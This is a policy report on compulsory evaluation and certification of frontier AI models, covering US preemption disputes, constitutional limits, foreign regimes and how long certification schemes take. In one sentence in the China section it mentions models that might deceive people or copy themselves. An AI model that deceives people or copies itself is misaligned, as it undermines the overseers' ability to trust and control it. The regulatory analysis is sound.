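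An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force must persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and no federal statute sets rules for frontier models. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement that would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Legal pressure can still change a state law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over it.

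The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked for three years any state rules on how developers build models. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft is the best federal framework yet proposed but does more harm than good because of this clause. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

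The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are still the core of the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but said state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The federal duty to publish a framework would start only a year after the bill became law.

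Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule. A developer does not train a separate frontier model for each state, and conflicting definitions or deadlines would cost money without making the model safer. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made this argument at a debate covered in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. States can answer that if the Under Secretary wrote weak national rules, Illinois could not require a better audit.

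On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Illinois could still go further, but a court would probably have to decide which law was more protective if, for example, a state required fewer audits than Congress but applied them to more companies.

### Constitutional limits on a federal mandate

Congress can regulate frontier models because companies sell them across state lines, but the Constitution limits how Congress can obtain and use information about them. No court has ruled on a federal duty to evaluate a frontier model, so cases about other industries are the best guides.

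The First Amendment restricts laws that compel companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial advertising. A duty to disclose that a model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks fits that principle better than a duty to give an opinion on whether the model might cause a catastrophe. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. It did so even though the state could keep the assessments confidential, so sending a risk report only to a regulator does not remove the problem. The government could argue that whether a model can help with a cyberattack is a fact about the product, unlike a judgment about which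 content is harmful. Having the government's own testers run the model and write the report would be legally safer still.

Government inspectors usually need a warrant or the owner's consent to search business premises. The Supreme Court allows exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it refused to add hotels to them. It also held that a hotel must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand for its guest records before it is punished for refusing. AI developers have far less history of regulation than the closely regulated industries, so they would probably get at least this protection.

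Hiring private auditors might not avoid the issue. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had required or strongly encouraged them. The FRONTIER Act lets auditors demand records and access to systems, with daily penalties for refusal, but its verification section sets out no procedure for contesting a demand before the penalties begin. Congress could fix this fairly easily by letting a developer ask a judge to review the demand first.

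A model's weights and training methods are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had a weaker claim to data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. A law that let evaluators use a model in a secure facility without publishing its secrets would therefore be much easier to defend than one that made the developer publish its weights. The FRONTIER Act lets companies redact trade secrets from public reports and exempts the auditors' reports from freedom of information requests.

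**Delegation to private auditors.** In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding rules for others. Congress can use private bodies if a public agency stays in charge. The Court applied that principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) when it upheld a telephone subsidy fund with a private administrator. The FRONTIER Act lets companies ignore an auditor's advice, which is its main weakness as a safety law but helps it against this kind of challenge, because such an auditor exercises little government power. A certification law that let a private auditor block a release would need to give an agency the final decision, or at least a real power to overrule the auditor.

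None of these cases rules out compulsory evaluation, but they favour a scheme in which developers disclose facts, can contest access before a judge, and face orders only from public officials. This would be slower than an export-control letter, especially if a developer appealed.

### Whether Congress should act now

The best argument for a mandate comes from June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models and influenced who could use OpenAI's, all without a law on such models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have an expiry date, written reasons and a hearing. Developers could no longer refuse an audit, but they would be protected against arbitrary intervention. Outside audits also have unusually wide support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates back them.

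Opponents can reply that the law would require auditors to make a judgment they don't yet know how to make. To license a verification organisation, the Under Secretary must find every part of its plan "adequate to ensure" that models reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. With today's tests, an Under Secretary who applied this standard honestly might license nobody, while a more lenient one would approve weak plans and the public would trust the resulting reports too much.

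The first outcome would keep the law's top tier from taking effect, because the duty to retain a verification organisation starts only a year after the first licence. An administration that disliked the law could get the same result by processing applications slowly. The annual compliance audit does not depend on a licence, and checking whether a company followed its own framework is much more feasible than judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The case for requiring disclosure, access and compliance audits now is therefore stronger than the case for requiring that judgment.

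### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but Trahan now has less reason to hurry or to accept his terms. The roundup cites a Politico report that she may advance a new version without him, with audit requirements for AI systems that help build other AI systems. She had not released its full text by the end of November.

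Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair that committee, which has the FRONTIER Act before it. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

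A Democratic House could pass a stronger bill on its own, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour. He might sign a moderate bill, since the accord he signed in September says it may make sense to write its steps into law. He would be less likely to sign one that leaves stronger state laws in force, because he has spent a year trying to remove them.

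The states may move first again. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

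## The UK, China and recognition of evaluations across borders

American developers want one national rule so that they don't have to satisfy every state separately. They could soon face the same problem across countries, because a model trained in California can have users in London, Brussels and Seoul on the day it launches. If each government insisted on its own evaluation, the same model would undergo similar tests several times. Governments could avoid this by requiring the same evaluation or by accepting one another's results, an arrangement called mutual recognition. Few governments now require an evaluation at all, and those that do are often looking for different things.

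### Testing by consent in the UK

The UK has some of the most experienced government testers, but no law requires developers to work with them. AISI, like CAISI, tests closed models by agreement. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block one that poses unacceptable risks, according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

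The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. AISI could warn ministers in such a case, but no AI law would let them stop the launch.

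A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that a new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release. Separating the two bodies would probably help AISI keep developers' trust.

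Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee describes them as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. This seriously limits British control over training, but it limits control over sales less. The EU imposes duties on developers that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and a British law could do the same. But the UK is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would give up less by leaving it.

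The government has not introduced such a bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for domestic legislation. An Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is before Parliament, but Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes it as the latest of several private members' bills on AI, and such bills rarely pass without government support. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could carry some extra requirements, but Burnham accepted that it does not cover the wider problem.

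The Commons committee argues that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Even if the British government signed an international promise of independent checks, it would still need a domestic law to keep that promise when a developer refused.

### The American request to test first

AISI's dependence on consent caused it trouble in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The London newspaper City AM also covered the request in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026).

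The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had also told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. A senior American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. This is a reasonable aim, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the first government to run it can repair its own networks before others learn about the flaws. But every other government could give the same reason for going first.

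Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. It said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, so the request may not have been the only reason for withholding it. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but it could not test Anthropic's model and had no legal means of obtaining it.

The US soon reversed its policy. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a newspaper report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that Britain had kept its access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government has published the terms,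 so it is unclear whether AISI gets new models at the same time as American agencies or after them.

Britain's institute temporarily lost some of its access, even though Britain is a close ally that has long shared intelligence with the US. A country with weaker ties to Washington would be less likely to get such a decision reversed within weeks.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's alternative to relying on goodwill is an agreement among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The UK will chair it in 2027, and he wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit that IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November of that year. The US, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU are all members. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

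1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

As proposed, the compact would be a political promise by the leaders who signed it. It would not oblige a state to pass a law, require an evaluation before release, give foreign testers access to a model or accept another country's results. Other governments could embarrass a country that broke the promise, but the G20 has no court and no power to fine anyone. The nearest precedent is a set of AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 under Japan's presidency. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) notes that these were non-binding.

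A year of negotiation could strengthen the text, but it could also weaken it because Burnham needs both the US and China to agree. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham will probably open private talks rather than make a large public move when he takes over the G20 in Miami in December.

The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to compulsory evaluation, but its effect depends on who counts as independent. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister described experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". If governments appointed these experts, this would resemble the embedded evaluation that the EU's AI Office is considering. But an auditor hired by the company under September's White House accord might also qualify, in which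 case the US could sign the compact without changing anything.

Experts would also need permission to report what they find, because another government can hardly rely on an evaluation whose main findings are redacted. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about the company's use of AI for safety work.

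President Trump has so far been hostile to global AI regulation, calling it a "globalist scheme". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He signed the accord with six AI companies in the same month, so he may object less to the checks than to other countries having a say in them.

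### China's compulsory filing

China already makes companies pass a test before they launch a chatbot. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most public chatbots, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Measures do not cover a model that a company uses only for research or for its own staff. An app built on a model that has already been through the process normally needs only a simpler local registration.

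The technical requirements are unusually exact. The version from 2024, which a national standard has since followed, lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of privacy. The company tests its own model or hires someone to do it:

- It writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
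- From a separate set of questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95 percent.
- From a set of questions that the model should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 percent, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the file goes to the national authority in Beijing. The procedure is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service until the authorities accept the filing. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the total has kept growing.

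This scheme includes a legal duty, a numerical pass mark and a body that gives a verdict, all of which certification of frontier models lacks elsewhere. It is also evidence that a large state can put hundreds of language-model services through a compulsory check without halting its AI industry.

The Chinese check is much easier to run than a test for dangerous capabilities. It measures how a chatbot answers a sample of questions, which anyone with ordinary access can observe. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities has to find the most that a skilled and determined person could get out of the model, perhaps with its safeguards removed. The 2024 requirements advise companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make weapons, but set no pass mark for any of this. A chatbot could meet every numerical requirement and still be very good at breaking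 into computer networks.

Some of the aims conflict. NIST has asked CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it counted how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's inaccurate claims and treated this as a fault. An answer that helps a model pass a Chinese evaluation could therefore count against it in one by CAISI. The two governments could not recognise each other's overall verdicts, although they might agree on how to test whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

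China may soon extend its AI rules. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover models during training and internal use, which the 2023 Measures leave out. The announcement does not settle whether companies will have to test for dangerous capabilities, or who would judge the results.

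### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is Asia's closest equivalent to the EU's approach. Its safety duties apply to the most advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The Act encourages outside certification but doesn't require it.

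The Act's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is very little for a large developer. A developer that neglects its safety duties would normally be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so companies had no reason to expect any before late January 2027. For now, the Act mainly serves to set out what the ministry expects of companies.

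Japan's AI law, which Parliament passed in May 2025, has no fines. Companies are asked to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. Ministers can put some pressure on a company by publicising its conduct. Japan also has an AI safety institute, but the law gives it no power to demand a model.

A developer could probably write one set of risk documents and adapt it for the EU and South Korea, since both want to know how the developer assessed and reduced the risks. This would save work even if neither formally recognised the other's evaluations. Japan could read the same documents if the developer offered them.

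### The steps of mutual recognition

The US and the EU already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, so an American inspector doesn't need to visit a plant in Ireland that Irish officials have just inspected. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve the medicine. Governments would also find it much easier to accept another country's measurements of a frontier model than its decision that the model is safe enough to sell.

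The first requirement is a **shared test**, and using the same questions is not enough. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a certain hacking task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task would report a score of about 20 percent. A laboratory that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as completed if any of them succeeds, would report about 89 percent:

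*1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89*

Both laboratories would have done their work correctly, yet one government might see a modest risk and the other an alarming one. A common standard would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools, the computing power and the scoring method.

Government institutes have practised evaluating models together. The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up facts and performance in different languages, to compare methods rather than judge the model. A second exercise put two models through safety tests in ten languages, including Korean, Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and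 people still had to check the grading done by AI models. A third, in 2025, tested agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information, assisting fraud and carrying out cyberattacks.

These exercises are good evidence that institutes can agree on a method, but weaker evidence that governments would rely on each other's results, because no model's release depended on the outcome. The first two also used models with public weights, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access to a company's secrets. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits this work on methods fairly well.

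Governments would then need laboratories they trust. In other fields, accreditation bodies in different countries check one another, so a French buyer can rely on a Korean laboratory's report without knowing anything about it. Until evaluators of frontier models have such a system, the institutes could test the same model separately and compare their results. An institute whose results regularly differed from the others' would have to find out why.

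Laboratories also need protected access to closed models. The American and British institutes came closest to sharing such access in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the developers' consent. If more countries took part, one institute could run the tests while experts from the others watched, or the developer could set up a secure site for all of them. Either arrangement would create fewer copies of a model's weights than sending them to every government, but would need an exemption from any new American export controls.

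**Legal acceptance** comes last, and without it a foreign report is only useful information. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets assessment bodies outside the EU do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. That could allow a laboratory in Seoul or London to assess a high-risk system for the European market. The article doesn't apply to general-purpose models.

The Commission could still use an AISI report as evidence when judging whether a company has met its duties. It might also appoint British experts for its own evaluation, if it considered them independent enough. CAISI or AISI could likewise draw on a European result, but neither British nor US federal law imposes a duty that the result could satisfy.

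### Trade pressure and secrecy

Some of the resistance to common evaluations is commercial. Besides opposing burdensome foreign regulation, CAISI is supposed to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Britain's AISI intends to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. If its proposals differ from American ones, the two institutes that have worked together most closely could end up promoting rival tests.

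The US has also used trade to influence other countries' rules. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. A month later the US suspended a technology agreement with the UK that covered AI. SITA's *Washington pozastavil implementáciu technologickej dohody s Britániou* reports that the White House wanted substantial progress in trade talks first, and that American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. Cooperation on AI suffered even though the dispute had little to do with it. A government that relied entirely on American test results might therefore lose access to them because of an unrelated trade dispute.

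Secrecy would remain a problem even between friendly governments. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is classified, and a detailed report on how a model helped make a weapon could help someone make one. Publishing the questions would also spoil many tests, because developers could train their models on the answers.

Allies can share some classified results through their security agencies, but a regulator needs evidence it can defend. If the AI Office restricted a model because of a classified American test, the company would normally be entitled to see the file and respond. The Office would have to either get permission to disclose the evidence or repeat the test itself. It could more easily accept a short statement of the method, the model version and the result, backed by an inspection of the laboratory. However, a company facing a large fine would have good reason to demand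 more.

### The pull of a large market

One jurisdiction's rules can spread to others without any agreement between them. In a 2012 article, the law professor Anu Bradford called the EU's version of this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in a large market must follow that market's rules, and it often applies them everywhere because making separate products would cost more.

Evaluation fits this pattern quite well. A developer trains a frontier model once, and a test of its ability to plan cyberattacks is equally informative for users in Paris and Chicago. Once the company has hired outside evaluators and written a safety report for the AI Office, it can use both elsewhere at little extra cost. Most leading American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the Code's requirements for outside evaluation can shape how they test models they also sell at home.

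A company can more easily divide its markets when it releases a model. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered the regulatory environment too unpredictable. A developer that dislikes a European evaluation could launch in the US first and in Europe months later. The AI Office would then be testing a model that millions of people elsewhere already used. If the Office ordered a safeguard, the company could add it for European users alone.

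China's experience suggests that a large market is not enough to make companies adopt a country's rules worldwide. The leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and they have not adopted its rules on political content elsewhere. Chinese developers can publish a model's weights, which lets foreigners retrain the model to remove the restrictions. Companies are more likely to adopt a foreign rule everywhere when their other customers want it or don't mind it. Few customers would object to a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

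Market pull is therefore more likely to spread testing than the legal power to act on the results. The EU could make outside evaluation normal practice at every major developer, and governments without a similar law would benefit from safer models. But they would still have no right to see the full results, and a developer could reduce its testing if it left the European market or the EU relaxed its rules. A government would need its own legal power to stop a dangerous model at home, even if it relied on a foreign laboratory for the evidence.

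## How long mandatory certification takes and what that implies for the early 2030s

A government that wants the power to stop a dangerous model needs a law, then standards, assessors and procedures to carry it out. In earlier certification schemes, setting these up usually took longer than passing the law. The US Defense Department has been trying since 2019 to make contractors get an outside cybersecurity certificate, but still doesn't enforce the requirement. The EU issued the first certificate under its Cybersecurity Act almost six years after passing it. Makers of older medical devices have until 2027 or 2028 to comply fully with a 2017 EU regulation. If AI certification moves at a similar speed, governments that want to enforce a scheme in 2032 need to pass a law by 2027 at the latest.

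### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificate

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is close to what some people want for AI. Accredited private assessors check companies against a written standard, and a company without a certificate loses business. The Pentagon created it because relying on contractors' own assurances had failed. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow the security rules in their contracts, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. That December, Congress told the Pentagon to build a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity.

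The department issued an interim rule in September 2020. Small firms, which make up about three-quarters of its contractors, worried about the cost and complexity, so the department announced a simpler version in November 2021. It took almost three more years to finish the rule for that version. A further rule, which let officials write the requirement into contracts, took effect on 10 November 2025. Most contractors could assess themselves in the first year, and outside certification was to become compulsory for many of them on 10 November 2026.

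In July 2026, four months before that date, the department suspended the requirement. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. In 2021 the department had estimated that an assessment would cost at most about $118,000. The Small Business Administration later estimated that it would cost a small firm up to $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

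Some contracts had already required an outside certificate. Contracting officers were told in a 3 September memo to remove those requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when the head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs. A task force has outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but outside certification has no new start date.

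The scheme might have failed in November even without the suspension, because it had too few assessors. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 contractors needed the certificate. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. A certificate lasts three years, so the assessors would have had to complete about 27,000 assessments a year. With two people on each, every assessor would have worked on about 84 a year.

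By May 2026 the number of firms had risen to 103. An industry executive estimated that roughly 1 percent of the companies that needed the certificate had one (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. The department could have issued waivers, but GAO thought that too many would undermine the scheme.

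The Pentagon already had a standard, the 110 security requirements it had applied to contractors since 2016, so nearly seven years of work went into checking compliance with them.

### Europe's slow certificates

The European Commission proposed the Cybersecurity Act in September 2017, and it took effect in June 2019. The Act set up a procedure for writing certification schemes, each for a type of product or service. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts the schemes. The Commission adopted the first one through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) on 31 January 2024. This scheme covers security products such as the chips in smart cards. The French cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates on 2 April 2025, according to ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025).

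That scheme took the EU more than four and a half years, even though it was adapted from the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating security products that dates from the 1990s. According to Thales, an electronics company that holds certificates under the scheme, 17 member states were already using a version of that method.

The EU certification scheme for cloud services is still unfinished. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) traces the debate to whether the certificate should cover only technical risks. Some governments also wanted it to address whether a foreign state could demand customers' data, which would have put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. A European certificate for frontier models, most of which are American, could easily provoke the same argument.

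In December 2025 seven member states called for a fundamental reset. *EU review of cyber rules shows slow certification process, seven countries say* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the states complained of slow, resource-intensive procedures that had produced one scheme in six years. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) found that ENISA also had trouble filling specialised posts.

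In January 2026, the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to simplify its certification procedures (*New measures strengthen cybersecurity resilience and capabilities*, 2026). ENISA would have one year to draft each scheme, according to TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers*. Certificates would remain voluntary unless another law required them, so the Act itself sets no date for enforcing certification.

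Medical devices are a better test of compulsion, because a manufacturer can't sell most of the riskier ones in Europe without a certificate from an outside organization, called a notified body. The Commission proposed the Medical Device Regulation in September 2012, after a French company, PIP, had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A notified body had certified PIP's quality system, but that did not stop the fraud. The regulation became law in spring 2017. It required notified bodies to qualify again under stricter rules and manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale.

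Assessors issued the first certificates in 2019, and the regulation has applied since 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. Older devices could stay on sale until May 2024 while their makers got new certificates. But Team-NB (2023), the assessors' association, wrote that by the end of 2021 it was evident that they could not all be recertified in time. Around the end of 2022, 36 bodies had qualified and another 26 had applied. Team-NB's *What are the timelines for obtaining CE certification* puts a typical assessment at 9 to 24 months, so even a body that qualified at the start of 2023 could have finished few assessments by the deadline.

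In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline because of an imminent risk of device shortages and a public health crisis, according to a notice from Romania's medicines agency, ANM (2023). Higher-risk devices such as implants now have until December 2027 and most others until December 2028, as EUbusiness explains. The extension came with conditions, but it shows that a government is likely to extend a deadline when assessors can't keep up with a product that people depend on. Hospitals, banks and software companies that depended on a frontier model would press for a similar extension.

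### Certificates that cross borders

Aircraft makers face less duplication than most manufacturers. When the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new Boeing, its European counterpart examines selected points rather than repeating every test, then issues its own certificate. The US and the EU signed the agreement that allows this in June 2008, and it took effect in May 2011. Both sides had experienced regulators by then, and the US had older agreements with individual European countries.

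The agreement left Europe free to depart from American judgment in some cases. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the European regulator grounded the type on 12 March 2019, a day before the US did. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021 after its own review, about two months after the US. An AI agreement would probably need to allow the same freedom, since no government would keep a model on sale that it believed dangerous just because another had certified it.

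The Common Criteria are a closer comparison for AI because they cover digital products and the tests can involve company secrets. Agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates, two years after the first version of the criteria was published. About 30 countries now take part. Wide recognition was possible partly because most governments used the certificates to guide their own purchases rather than to restrict what companies could sell.

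In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement, and they now generally recognise certificates only at the lower levels of assurance, unless they have jointly written detailed requirements for that type of product. Recognition is therefore weakest for the most thorough evaluations, in which a laboratory searches for flaws that a skilled attacker could exploit. A certificate for dangerous AI capabilities would need evaluations of that kind.

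### Counting back from 2032

The table compares the certification schemes with two newer EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act makes basic security a condition of selling hardware and software in the EU, but lets most makers assess their own products. The last row covers only the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models. "Law" means the date the law took effect.

| Scheme | Proposal | Law | First certificates | Enforcement | Time from law to enforcement | Main cause of delay |
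|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CMMC** | 2019 | December 2019 | Early 2025 | Planned for November 2026, then suspended | 7 years so far | Cost, redesign, too few assessors |
| **EU Cybersecurity Act** | September 2017 | June 2019 | April 2025 | None, as certificates are voluntary | Nearly 6 years to the first certificate | Slow drafting, disputes between states |
| **Medical Device Regulation** | September 2012 | May 2017 | 2019 | May 2021; older devices by December 2027 or 2028 | 4 years; over 10 for older devices | Too few assessors, pandemic |
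| **Cyber Resilience Act** | September 2022 | December 2024 | Not yet general | Planned for December 2027 | 3 years | None so far |
| **AI Act, model evaluation** | April 2021 | August 2024 | No certificate | Powers began in August 2026 | 2 years | None |

The two short intervals are for laws that don't require most companies to wait for a certificate from an outside assessor. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A government can start demanding documents or access once it has a few dozen staff, but it can't require a certificate until enough assessors are ready to issue one.

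Five to seven years is a fair estimate for a scheme that does require an outside certificate:

*latest year for the law = year of enforcement − years from law to enforcement*

On that timeline, enforcement in 2032 would require a law passed between 2025 and 2027. None of the large jurisdictions passed a law requiring certificates for frontier models in 2025 or 2026. A law passed in 2027 could still be enforced in 2032 if the remaining steps took five years.

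The Cybersecurity Act took 21 months to go from proposal to law, the Cyber Resilience Act took 27, and the Medical Device Regulation took more than four and a half years. If the Commission proposed an AI certification law in mid-2027 and it took as long as these did, it would take effect between early 2029 and early 2032. If enforcement began five years later, it would start between 2034 and 2037. Even with a three-year wait, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, it would start between 2032 and 2035.

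Congress has occasionally moved much faster. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after an accounting fraud, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following July. By late 2004, less than two and a half years after the law was signed, large public companies had to have an outside auditor examine their internal financial controls. But the US already had large accounting firms and a trained profession. A similar law for frontier AI would start with smaller audit firms and fewer trained auditors.

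### Where AI differs from the precedents

The assessor shortage that affected CMMC and medical devices should be easier to solve for AI. The Pentagon had about 870 contractors for each of its 92 assessment firms. With perhaps 5 to 15 frontier developers to assess, a dozen good assessment organisations might be enough. Cost, the Pentagon's stated reason for the suspension, also matters less, because a $600,000 assessment that could ruin a five-person machine shop would be a negligible expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

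The EU also has a head start in law. The Commission can order an evaluation now, and Article 56 of the AI Act lets it give a code of practice "general validity" across the Union. The Commission might use this power to extend the Code's outside evaluations to companies that have not signed, although a company could argue that general validity doesn't make a voluntary code binding. Requiring a certificate before sale would need new legislation.

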